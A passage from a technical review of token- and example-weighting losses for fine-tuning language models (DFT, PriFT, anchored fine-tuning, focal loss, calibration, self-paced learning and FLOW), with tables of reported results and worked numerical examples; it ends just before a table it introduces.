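In the limit, DFT favours the data's most common answer, whatever the model preferred at the start, while weights from the frozen starting model preserve that model's preference permanently. The table gives the final probability of "Canberra" in two situations where the only possible answers are Canberra and Sydney.

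| Share of labels that say Canberra | Starting probability of "Canberra" | NLL | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Loss weights computed from the frozen starting model's confidence protect its confident answers against labels that mostly contradict them, whether those answers are right or wrong. But if every label for Australia's capital were Canberra, training with these frozen weights would also eventually produce the right answer.

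Real training is unlikely to get near the DFT limit when the most common token starts out improbable. Training takes small gradient steps, and for a single context DFT's average update is the same as reinforcement learning with each token's frequency as its reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated that kind of learning from a deliberately bad start, and the policy stayed near a wrong option for about eight million steps. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) attributed this delay to the tiny updates that an option with near-zero probability receives, and found that cross-entropy updates avoid it. Most long contexts also occur only once in a training set, so the starting model's preferences probably matter much more in practice than the limit suggests.

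### Changing only the source of the weight

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, tested the two sources directly. Their simplest method, PriFT-prob, keeps DFT's rule but takes the weight from the starting model:

loss = −p₀ ln p

The developer needs to run the starting model over the training set only once, storing one number per token. When training makes two passes through the data, this adds about 17% to the computation.

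For a controlled comparison, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and measured its average accuracy on three medical tests. They tested each of five rules twice, first with probabilities or entropies from the model in training and then with those from the frozen starting model. Accuracy was 31.40% before training and 33.37% after ordinary SFT.

| Rule | Model in training (%) | Starting model (%) |
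|---|---|---|
| Weight each token by its probability | 29.59 | 35.81 |
| Train only on the likelier half of tokens | 27.32 | 30.59 |
| Train only on the less likely half | 33.78 | 35.68 |
| Train only on the half with higher entropy | 31.04 | 33.91 |
| Train only on the half with lower entropy | 24.27 | 27.37 |

Every rule worked better with confidence from the frozen starting model, by two to six points. When the confidence came from the model in training, four of the five rules left that model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

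Wang and colleagues then followed the probabilities of target tokens in 64 held-out examples during DFT. Early in training, the correlation with the starting model's probabilities dropped to around 0.8, and the average difference rose to about 0.18. When they sorted the tokens into five equal groups by starting probability, the median probability rose to nearly 1 in the top groups and fell towards 0 in the lowest. Ordinary SFT produced the same pattern more weakly, so the moving weight amplifies a tendency that fine-tuning already has.

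Stability alone doesn't explain the benefit of a frozen weight. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reference models with DFT on varying amounts of data, froze them, and used them to weight the training of a fresh model on 10,000 other examples. A reference fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples gave clearly worse results than the untouched starting model. With enough fine-tuning, the frozen reference did worse than weights from the model in training. References trained with ordinary SFT deteriorated less, which suggests that much of the damage comes from DFT's sharpening.

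Freezing the weight can make a confident error slower to correct. With a frozen weight of 0.01, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 100 times as many small steps as with NLL. DFT takes about 19 times as many as NLL, because its weight grows as the model learns.

### Why the less likely half did better

In the medical comparison, training on the less likely half of the tokens beat training on the more likely half by five to six points, whichever model supplied the probabilities. This seems to contradict the mathematics experiments in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, where training on the most likely tenth of tokens was enough for a large gain and the least likely tenth caused most of the harm.

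This is partly because a token in the less likely half can still have a probability as high as 0.7 if most of the text is predictable. The more likely half may then consist largely of tokens with probabilities near 1, from which the model can learn little. Li and colleagues found lower starting probabilities in medicine than in mathematics, so more of the useful medical content may be among the less likely tokens. LLaMA-2-7B also answered only about a third of the medical questions correctly before training, so it probably gave many correct answers a fairly low probability. A rule that drops those tokens would remove the material the exam tests.

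The results also look less contradictory given the size of each push. Weighting by the starting probability scored 35.81% and keeping the less likely half scored 35.68%, although the two rules appear to favour opposite tokens. At the start of training, the push under the first rule is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and this peaks at p = 0.5. The second rule mostly removes tokens that would have had little push anyway. Both rules therefore train heavily on tokens of middling probability. They treat the least likely tokens differently, but this comparison cannot show whether those tokens are noise. Removing only the least likely tenth would be more informative. So would training on a random half, because training on fewer tokens may itself limit the damage.

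*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) weights each token's loss according to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. The weight peaks at a chosen gap and falls on both sides, so tokens the model already predicts confidently and tokens to which it assigns very low probability both get little weight.

Wang and colleagues' second method, PriFT-mass, is also meant to keep difficult but plausible tokens. It adds up the starting model's probabilities for the target and every other token that is no more likely than the target. If the total is at least 0.5, the method trains on the target with ordinary NLL; otherwise, it skips the target. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The method would train on the second token if it were the target, because the total would be 0.70, but would skip the third, whose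 total would be 0.45.

If 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, a target among them scores 1 and is kept. If the target has a probability of 0.02 and another token has 0.98, the target scores 0.02 and is dropped. Like EAFT, PriFT-mass therefore limits training on labels that contradict a confident prediction but still trains the model where it is uncertain. Unlike EAFT, it also gives full weight to labels that match a confident prediction.

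With 100,000 medical examples, PriFT-mass raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 38.1% for PriFT-prob, 33.5% for SFT and 31.6% for DFT. But PriFT-mass is even worse than PriFT-prob at correcting confident errors. If the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 and "Sydney" 0.90, PriFT-mass never trains directly on the label "Canberra", however often it appears.

### Anchoring the model instead of the weight

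*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* keeps DFT's moving weight and adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

loss = DFT loss + λ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions and pulls each logit with strength λ(p₀ − p). This pull is weak at λ = 0.05, the value used in the main experiments. In the two-token setting, a target token with a starting probability of 0.30 would settle at about 0.97 instead of 1, so the penalty does more to prevent near-certainty than to resist a repeated label.

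The experiments also tested SFT with the same kind of penalty but without DFT's weight. Each cell gives average accuracy, for LLaMA-2-7B on medicine and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Task and number of examples | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | SFT with penalty (%) | DFT (%) | Anchored DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.38 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
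| Mathematics, 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.04 | 30.50 |

In medicine with 10,000 examples, the weight alone and the penalty alone each left the model slightly worse than before training, but together they added more than ten points. Part of the reason may be a difference in scale: NLL pushes an unlikely token with a strength close to 1, so a penalty of 0.05 has little effect, whereas DFT's push is small enough for the penalty to matter. This fits the mathematics results, where the penalty made almost no difference to SFT, but it doesn't explain why the penalty hurt SFT in medicine.

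Anchored DFT did not improve further with ten times as much medical data, so it probably brought out knowledge that LLaMA-2-7B already had. The paper acknowledges that the method still relies on what the starting model knows. Keeping the reference model in memory raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A LoRA version needed only 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45%.

Developers have since used the approach on a much larger model. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes anchored training of a model with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. This version evaluates the penalty only on the target token:

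p₀/p − 1 − ln(p₀/p)

That change matters for confident errors. The DFT term raises ln p with strength p, while the penalty lowers it with strength 0.1(1 − p₀/p). Suppose a correct token starts at probability 0.01. At 0.02, the upward strength is 0.02 and the downward strength is 0.05, so the probability falls back. The two strengths balance at about 0.011, and the DFT term is stronger again only above about 0.089. The formula implies that a token starting below 0.025 will stall almost where it began, unless training on other examples raises it past the range where the penalty is stronger. The original penalty doesn't cause this stall in the two-token setting, because its downward strength at 0.02 is only 0.0005.

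### Fewer kinds of answer

Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem and calculated two scores. Avg@16 is the average accuracy of all the answers. Pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, it scores 50% on both measures. If it solves each problem in 4 of 16 attempts, its Avg@16 is 25% and its Pass@16 is 100%.

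They trained the models on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions. Each cell gives Avg@16, then Pass@16.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.95 / 64.12 | 29.87 / 66.40 |
| SFT | 23.54 / 55.52 | 23.22 / 55.03 |
| DFT | 35.89 / 53.86 | 36.36 / 57.41 |
| Anchored DFT | 35.90 / 60.85 | 35.01 / 62.33 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.65 / 68.62 | 36.65 / 63.77 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 / 69.60 | 39.21 / 65.58 |

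DFT made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more accurate on average, but the model solved fewer problems within 16 attempts (Pass@16) than before. Taking the weight from the starting model instead, with nothing else changed, raised Pass@16 by 14.76 points. The gap was about the same across three random seeds. It also remained when Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1, so a difference in effective learning rate doesn't explain it. On Qwen3-8B-Base the gain was 6.36 points, and no method restored the Pass@16 that the model had before training.

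The benefit to average accuracy is less reliable. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-prob and DFT had the same Avg@16 of 31.4%, although PriFT-prob's Pass@16 was more than nine points higher. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, PriFT-prob's Avg@16 was 2.6 points lower than DFT's. This pattern would be expected if the moving weight mainly removes alternatives. After DFT, a large share of tokens had near-zero entropy.

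Researchers had noticed a similar loss of variety before DFT. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) introduced GOLD, which also weights tokens by their probability but takes the probabilities from a periodically updated copy of the model. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) found that GOLD produced the most repetitive and least diverse text of the methods it compared. Wang and colleagues tried a similar compromise between the frozen model and the model in training, using a running average of the model's parameters to compute the probabilities. Pass@16 generally improved as the average moved more slowly, but never exceeded the result with the frozen starting model.

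The lost variety also seems to limit later reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-8B-Base model first trained with DFT reached 39.6% Avg@16, compared with 42.7% for SFT and 46.2% for PriFT-prob.

Freezing can also help when the model always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. On programming tests run this way, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 51.8% before training, 42.2% after DFT and 55.3% after PriFT-prob. A smaller coding model, however, fell from 46.0% to 43.0% with PriFT-prob.

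### Giving the frozen model the answer

The quality of frozen weights is limited by the model that supplies them. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* tries to improve these weights by giving the frozen starting model a hint. For a mathematics problem, that model is given the reference final answer while it assigns a probability to each token of the worked solution, and this probability becomes the token's weight. The model in training is given only the problem and the solution so far.

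By Bayes' rule, the new weight is

ordinary frozen weight × (chance of the final answer with this token ÷ chance without it)

where both chances are the starting model's own estimates, given the solution so far. Suppose a step has an ordinary weight of 0.2 and raises the estimated chance of reaching the reference answer from 0.3 to 0.6. Its weight doubles to 0.4. A step that lowered the chance to 0.15 would get 0.1.

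The experiments used 10,000 NuminaMath examples and eight sampled answers per problem, at a lower temperature than Wang and colleagues used. Each cell gives Avg@8, then Pass@8.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.45 / 48.05 | 33.72 / 61.08 | 42.69 / 63.31 |
| SFT | 25.98 / 50.62 | 33.86 / 57.54 | 36.41 / 56.29 |
| DFT | 29.64 / 46.43 | 35.93 / 49.81 | 42.14 / 58.47 |
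| PriFT | 27.78 / 54.81 | 38.68 / 59.80 | 48.63 / 65.96 |
| Frozen weights with the answer | 32.94 / 55.65 | 42.73 / 64.69 | 47.80 / 64.89 |

PriFT's Pass@8 was seven to ten points above DFT's on all three models, which confirms that frozen weights preserve variety. The hint helped the two smaller models but not Qwen3-8B-Base. A variant that trains only on tokens whose weight is above their solution's average did better on that model, at 49.74% and 67.70%.

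Freezing the weighting model still helped when it was given the answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, weighting with a frozen copy gave scores 3.1 points higher on Avg@8 than weighting with a copy that changed during training, but only 0.8 points higher on Pass@8. Providing the answer may already limit how far the changing copy's loss weights can drift towards the model's own preferences.

For programming, *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* gives the frozen model a short description of the reference program's algorithm, data structures and boundary checks. This led to an average score of 59.7%, compared with 57.7% when the frozen model was given the whole program. The full code makes even routine tokens easy to predict, so a high probability is less useful for identifying the tokens that matter.

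The hint could raise the weight of a correct label when the starting model is confident in a wrong answer. A model that favours "Sydney" may give "Canberra" a high probability once it has read that the reference answer is Canberra. But the mathematics hints come from the training solutions themselves. If a solution wrongly gave "Melbourne", the same procedure would raise the weight of "Melbourne", so the method depends on someone having checked the answers first.

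## Focal loss and calibration

Focal loss relies on the assumption that, when someone has checked the answers, an unlikely label usually means the model has something to learn. It gives almost no weight to examples that the model already predicts confidently, so most of the gradient comes from examples it gets wrong. Researchers designed it for object detection and later found that it could also improve calibration. The effect on calibration also matters for DFT, EAFT and PriFT, discussed in the preceding sections, because they all compute their weights from the model's confidence.

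### Rare objects and plentiful background

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, trained a detector that checks about 100,000 overlapping regions of each photograph. Nearly all of the regions contain only background, which the detector soon learns to recognise. Each one adds little to the loss, but together they can outweigh the few regions that contain objects. Focal loss adds a factor that shrinks as p, the probability of the correct label, approaches 1:

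loss = −(1 − p)^g ln p

Focal loss equals NLL at g = 0. At g = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the focal loss of an example with p = 0.9 is a hundredth of its NLL.

The effect on the gradient is slightly different, because the factor itself changes with p. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is

g(1 − p)^(g−1) ln p − (1 − p)^g / p

Since p changes with the target logit at a rate of p(1 − p), the gradient on that logit is w(p − 1), where

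w = (1 − p)^g − g p (1 − p)^(g−1) ln p

The logarithm is negative, so the second term adds to the weight. The table compares the resulting pushes at g = 2 with those of NLL and −p.

| Target probability | Focal weight | Focal push | NLL push | Push under −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

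The weight never exceeds about 1.22, so focal loss barely increases the gradient from a confident error. It mainly shrinks the gradients from targets the model already gives high probability. Under NLL, a target with probability 0.01 gets ten times the gradient of a target with probability 0.9. Under focal loss, it gets about 370 times as much.

For the detector, suppose 99,900 background regions have p = 0.99 and 100 regions with objects have p = 0.1. The background supplies 92% of the total push under NLL but less than 0.3% under focal loss. In the experiments, average precision was 31.1 with NLL rebalanced between objects and background, and 34.0 with focal loss. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, while training only on the regions with the highest loss reached 32.8.

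Robust losses give less weight to outliers, and Lin and colleagues noted that focal loss does the opposite. It is therefore a poor choice when many labels are wrong. If a model correctly favours "Canberra" and the label says "Melbourne", focal loss treats this as a hard example and pushes the model towards "Melbourne".

### Do easy tokens crowd out important ones?

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that common phrases and routine syntax take up most of the training signal in SFT, so language models fail to learn the rarer tokens on which correct reasoning depends. They call this gradient starvation and state it as an inequality, in which the average gradient is much larger from an easy token than from a hard one.

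For NLL, this inequality is backwards if "easy" means that the model already predicts the token well. A token with probability 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while a token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. Easy tokens can therefore supply more of the total push only if they outnumber hard ones by more than 19 to one, or by more than 95 to one if the easy tokens have probability 0.99.

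Detection data can reach such ratios, but text often doesn't. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, with 80 at 0.95, 10 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.05, the 80 easy tokens supply 22% of the total push and the 10 hardest supply 51%. The push on easy tokens also shrinks as the model learns them, which partly corrects the imbalance.

A weaker version of the argument could still be right, because pushes on logits differ from changes to parameters. Many small parameter changes in the same direction can add up to more than a few large ones in unrelated directions. In the example, 80 aligned pushes of 0.05 add up to 4.0, while ten mutually perpendicular pushes of 0.95 combine to 3.0. Measuring the parameter gradients of both groups would show how often this happens.

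Even if easy tokens crowd out hard ones, giving more weight to every unlikely token is a doubtful remedy. Focal loss at g = 2 would raise the share of the ten hardest tokens from 51% to 79%. The *ProFit* study found that interchangeable wording dominated the low-probability range, and Li and colleagues found that the least likely tokens caused most of the harm in mathematics. Focal loss would probably do worse than NLL on that kind of data. It makes more sense for short, verified answers, where an unlikely target is more often a fact the model lacks.

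### Why a weaker push can improve calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counts gaps in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't measure whether the model gives good answers higher confidence than bad ones. As Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a model that gives 25% to each of four options, whatever the question, can have an ECE of zero. Its confidence would be useless for weighting, since every label would get the same weight.

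*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) links overconfidence to the effect of NLL once a model classifies its training examples correctly. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.99 on such an example still lowers the loss. A network can do this by enlarging its parameters, and so its logits, which also makes it more confident when it is wrong. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, an image classifier's average loss on misclassified test images rose late in training while its loss on correctly classified ones kept falling.

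Focal loss removes most of this pressure, because its weight is only 0.03 at p = 0.9. Mukhoti and colleagues also related it to a bonus for entropy. When g is at least 1, (1 − p)^g is at least 1 − gp, and multiplying both sides by −ln p gives

focal loss ≥ −ln p − g(−p ln p)

The right-hand side is NLL minus g times the target's contribution to the entropy. Lowering focal loss therefore lowers an upper bound on a loss that rewards less certain predictions. But the bound is loose. With one fixed label and g = 2, the right-hand side is lowest at p = 0.73, while focal loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. The weak gradient at high confidence probably explains focal loss's effect on calibration better than the bound does.

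Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses before and after temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, T, chosen on held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but neither changes which answer the model ranks first. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with g = 3 for focal loss.

| Task | NLL | NLL, rescaled | Focal | Focal, rescaled |
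|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images (ResNet-50) | 17.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images (ResNet-50) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | 17.9 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 7.4 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 1.8 |

Focal loss greatly reduced ECE on the first three tasks, although temperature scaling alone did about as well or better. On the film reviews, focal loss more than doubled ECE. The best temperature there was 0.5, so the model's confidence had become much too low. A version that used g = 5 for examples where the correct class had a probability below 0.2, and g = 3 for the rest, lowered ECE to 9.2, which was still worse than with NLL.

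### The optimum is not the true probability

The film reviews illustrate a general problem. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any g above 0, so predicting the true probabilities does not generally minimise it. A perfectly trained model would still rank the most likely class first, but its top probability would be too low whenever it lay between 0.5 and 1, apart from special cases such as an exact tie. A low top probability can be too high.

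*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose the same input occurs 100 times, with 80 positive labels and 20 negative ones. NLL is lowest when the model predicts 0.80, where the average upward push from the positive labels and the average downward push from the negative ones are both 0.16. With focal loss at g = 2, the upward push at 0.80 is only 0.018 and the downward push is 0.185, because the positive labels are easy at that prediction and the negative ones are hard. The prediction therefore falls until the two pushes balance, at a little over 0.62. The loss −p instead makes the model overconfident, because it is lowest here when the model predicts 1.

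This seems to contradict the improvements in ECE, which Komisarenko and Kull attribute to two errors that partly cancel. Networks trained with NLL are usually overconfident on new examples, and focal loss makes networks underconfident on the training examples. How well the errors cancel depends on g and on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been, so the same g can help on one task and hurt on another.

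The underconfidence is also reversible in principle. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities from those of a perfectly trained focal model. For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull found that this correction is almost the same as temperature scaling, with

1/T ≈ 0.95g + 0.85

At g = 2, the correction multiplies the logit by 2.75, which turns a prediction of 0.62 or 0.63 back into about 0.8. But applying it to a network that is already overconfident on new examples would bring back the overconfidence, so a developer should choose the temperature on held-out data.

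### Recalibrating an overconfident model

If a developer is going to rescale the model's outputs anyway, its calibration before rescaling doesn't matter much. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the training loss should then preserve the differences between easy and hard examples, even if the model becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, focal loss had a lower ECE than NLL before temperature scaling (3.0 compared with 6.4), but a higher one afterwards (1.39 compared with 0.95). On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 19.5 to 1.35 for NLL, but only from 2.3 to 2.1 for focal loss.

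Wang, Feng and Zhang suggest that focal loss and similar methods squeeze the logits of easy and hard examples into a narrow range. Temperature scaling can stretch that range, but it can't separate examples that training has made indistinguishable. This is consistent with the formula for recovering true probabilities, which assumes perfect training, but it conflicts with Mukhoti and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, where focal loss still did better after temperature scaling. The two studies used different networks, and Wang, Feng and Zhang chose the g that gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, which may not be the best value afterwards.

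They also tested the opposite weighting, inverse focal loss:

loss = −(1 + p)^g ln p

Inverse focal loss multiplies the NLL gradient by (1 + p)^g + g p (1 + p)^(g−1) ln p. At g = 2, this weight is 0.70 at p = 0.1, 1.21 at 0.5 and 3.25 at 0.9. The gradient on the target's logit is still larger for an unlikely target (0.63 at p = 0.1) than for a likely one (0.32 at p = 0.9), so this loss reinforces the model's existing predictions much less than −p does. After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss beat NLL on both CIFAR datasets. NLL did well on an easier set of digit images, and a mild focal loss did best on newsgroup posts.

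Later results are just as mixed. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, trained the same network on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 2.6 with NLL, 5.5 with focal loss and 3.9 with inverse focal loss. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 7.1, 2.4 and 9.8. They write that focal loss produces overconfident predictions, but the temperatures they fitted were below 1 for focal loss in every test and above 1 for inverse focal loss, which suggests the reverse.

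*AdaFocal* (2022) adjusts g for groups of examples according to whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on similar validation examples, and switches to inverse focal loss when focal loss makes the model underconfident. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) modifies the loss to reduce underconfidence. It did well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, although they report that its code works in the opposite direction from what its designers intended.

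### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch, but a model being fine-tuned may already know much of the material. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this prior knowledge affects calibration by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on a fixed number of science questions and varying the share that the model could already answer. Calibration worsened as that share rose.

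When the questions were new, accuracy and confidence rose together. When all the questions were known, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, and on questions from other datasets the model's average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Mukhoti and colleagues described the same problem late in training, but here it starts almost immediately because the model has so little left to learn. Losses that favour likely tokens would probably make it worse, since they focus training even more on material the model already predicts well.

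Removing known examples was not a reliable solution. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on one set of science questions and worsened it on another. The researchers instead designed CogCalib, which adds a penalty on confidence only when an example's NLL is below a threshold:

loss = NLL + α × penalty, if NLL ≤ t
loss = NLL, otherwise

One possible penalty is label smoothing, which moves a small share of the target probability to the other answers. The researchers update the threshold t during training, using a set of questions with checkable answers. Both this method and focal loss discourage certainty about examples the model has already learned, but only this method leaves the ordinary NLL update unchanged on unlikely targets, including those that contradict a confident error.

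CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining accuracy. On multiple-choice tasks, its ECE was 56% lower than with temperature scaling. The threshold identified known examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only about 84% on open-ended ones. This is partly because a low NLL on a multiple-choice option nearly guarantees that the model ranks that option first, whereas a free-form answer can have a high NLL just because the model would word it differently.

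### Calibration before and after preference training

Preference training is another source of overconfidence. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, a calibrated model would give that answer 70% of the pair's combined probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training typically pushes this share higher, and that the effect spreads to other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the model then puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

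The preference-trained models tested had expected calibration errors of 14.2% to 20.1%. Further fine-tuning on questions and correct answers from a particular subject reduced this to 2.4% to 6.5%. The method starts from the finished model, so it doesn't need the pretrained version. In one variant, the model also learns to predict the text of the questions, to give it more knowledge of the subject.

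Xiao and colleagues found that calibration got worse again when they continued fine-tuning for higher accuracy, so they added a penalty based on ECE for this case. At each round, the method groups the training questions by the model's confidence, measures the model's accuracy in each group, and trains its confidence towards that accuracy. If the model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% right, the penalty pushes its confidence towards 70%. The penalty treats right and wrong answers in a group alike, so it can reduce overall overconfidence without identifying which answers are wrong.

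Differences in the starting point and the amount of training may explain why this method succeeded even though fine-tuning on known questions has been found to cause overconfidence. A badly overconfident model can become better calibrated when correct answers contradict some of its confident ones, whereas repeated training on questions it already answers correctly mostly makes it more certain. Testing Xiao and colleagues' method separately on known and unknown questions would help confirm this explanation.

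Other researchers train probabilities or confidence estimates directly. For prompts whose outputs should follow a known distribution, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) samples outputs from that distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary cross-entropy. This relies on cross-entropy being strictly proper. If there were two possible outputs and one should appear 70% of the time, focal loss with g = 2 would train the model to give it a probability of only about 58%. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate classifier to estimate whether the model's answers are correct, using focal loss among other losses.

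### How overconfidence changes the weights

Researchers who argue for trusting a model's probabilities usually assume a pretrained model. Li and colleagues, for example, justify studying prior-leaning losses partly by saying that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated. But developers often fine-tune chat models, as in several of the EAFT experiments, and the same formula can then produce quite different weights.

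Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.70, and preference training doubles every logit without changing the information the model has learned. The probability of "Canberra" then falls to 0.16, and that of "Sydney" rises to 0.84. If the training label is "Canberra", the weights on its loss change as follows.

| Weight on "Canberra" | Base model | After preference training |
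|---|---|---|
| DFT (weight p) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAFT, relative to the base model | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Focal loss, g = 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

DFT gives the correct label about half as much weight as before, and EAFT gives it about 30% less, although the model has learned nothing new about Australia. Focal loss gives the label more weight than before. If the weights came from a frozen starting model, as in PriFT, the lower weight would last for the whole run.

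In this example, dividing the chat model's logits by 2 before computing the weights would restore the original values. A developer could look for a suitable temperature using held-out questions with checked answers. But real preference training also changes which answers the model ranks first, and a single temperature can't reverse that. If the base model is available, using it to compute the weights may be simpler, but the base model may give low probabilities to the chat format and style for reasons unrelated to the facts.

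A low ECE on multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that the weights are sound for every token in a long answer. Xiao and colleagues calculate confidence by comparing only the probabilities of the option letters. In free text, the probability of "Canberra" also depends on how likely the model is to name the city at that point in the sentence. A model could be well calibrated about which city is the capital and still give the correct token a low weight because it assigned a higher probability to different phrasing.

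## Weighting whole examples and ordering them by difficulty

Differences in phrasing matter less when a method scores a whole example instead of each token. The method can give every token in an answer the same weight, or hold the example back until later in training. It still needs a way to determine which examples are hard and why.

### Self-paced learning

Self-paced learning trains first on the examples that currently have the lowest loss and gradually adds harder ones. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) introduced it for models that must infer something the labels leave out, such as a car's location in a photograph. Ordinary training of such models often settles on a poor solution.

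The method gives each example i a switch vᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it isn't. It then looks for the switches and model parameters that minimise

Σᵢ vᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ)

plus the usual penalty on large parameters. Here ℓᵢ is the example's loss and λ is a threshold. With the parameters held fixed, including an example adds ℓᵢ − λ to the total and leaving it out adds nothing, so the best choice is to include it only if its loss is below λ. Training alternates between choosing the examples and refitting the model to them.

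Raising λ turns this rule into a curriculum. With NLL, a threshold of 0.69 admits single-token examples with a target probability above 0.5. Kumar and colleagues raised the threshold by 30% each round. At that rate, the next two rounds would admit examples above about 0.41 and 0.31. A correctly labeled example with a target probability of 0.01 would not be admitted until the eighth increase, unless training on the other examples lowered its loss sooner.

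Once self-paced learning uses every example, its objective is the same as in ordinary training. It therefore delays correcting a confident error but eventually gives that example full weight. It also delays mislabeled examples and then gives them full weight, unless the developer stops early.

In one test, Kumar and colleagues classified DNA sequences by whether they bind to a given protein. For one of five proteins, ordinary training got stuck, and self-paced learning cut the error rate from 35.4% to 30.8%. For the other four, the two methods' error rates differed by 0.6 percentage points or less.

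### Fixed weights from the starting model

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, use a smoother rule and never update it. Their method, FLOW, which Diao and colleagues used as a baseline for EAFT, gives each example the weight

w = exp(−ℓ/τ)

where ℓ is the starting model's average loss per token on the example, and τ is the median of these losses across the dataset. The formula comes from minimising the weighted average of the losses plus a penalty, τ Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ, that discourages putting all the weight on a few examples.

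If the median loss is 0.70, three examples would get the following weights.

| Starting loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 2.80 | 0.018 |

FLOW's weight equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, raised to the power 1/τ. FLOW is therefore close to PriFT-prob, which also uses frozen probabilities as weights, but FLOW applies one weight to the whole answer.

FLOW's effect on a confident error depends on the length of the answer. If the training answer is the single word "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. With a median loss of 0.70, the example's weight is 0.0014, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If "Canberra" is instead one of 20 tokens and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.95, the average loss is only 0.28. In a dataset with a median loss of 0.30, that gives a weight of 0.39. "Canberra" still supplies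 most of the answer's gradient, so the model can correct the error.

### Learning against forgetting

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics examples. They tested the new skill on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested general ability on commonsense questions, MMLU and the programming tasks in MBPP. The table also includes a standard method for reducing forgetting, which penalizes the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones.

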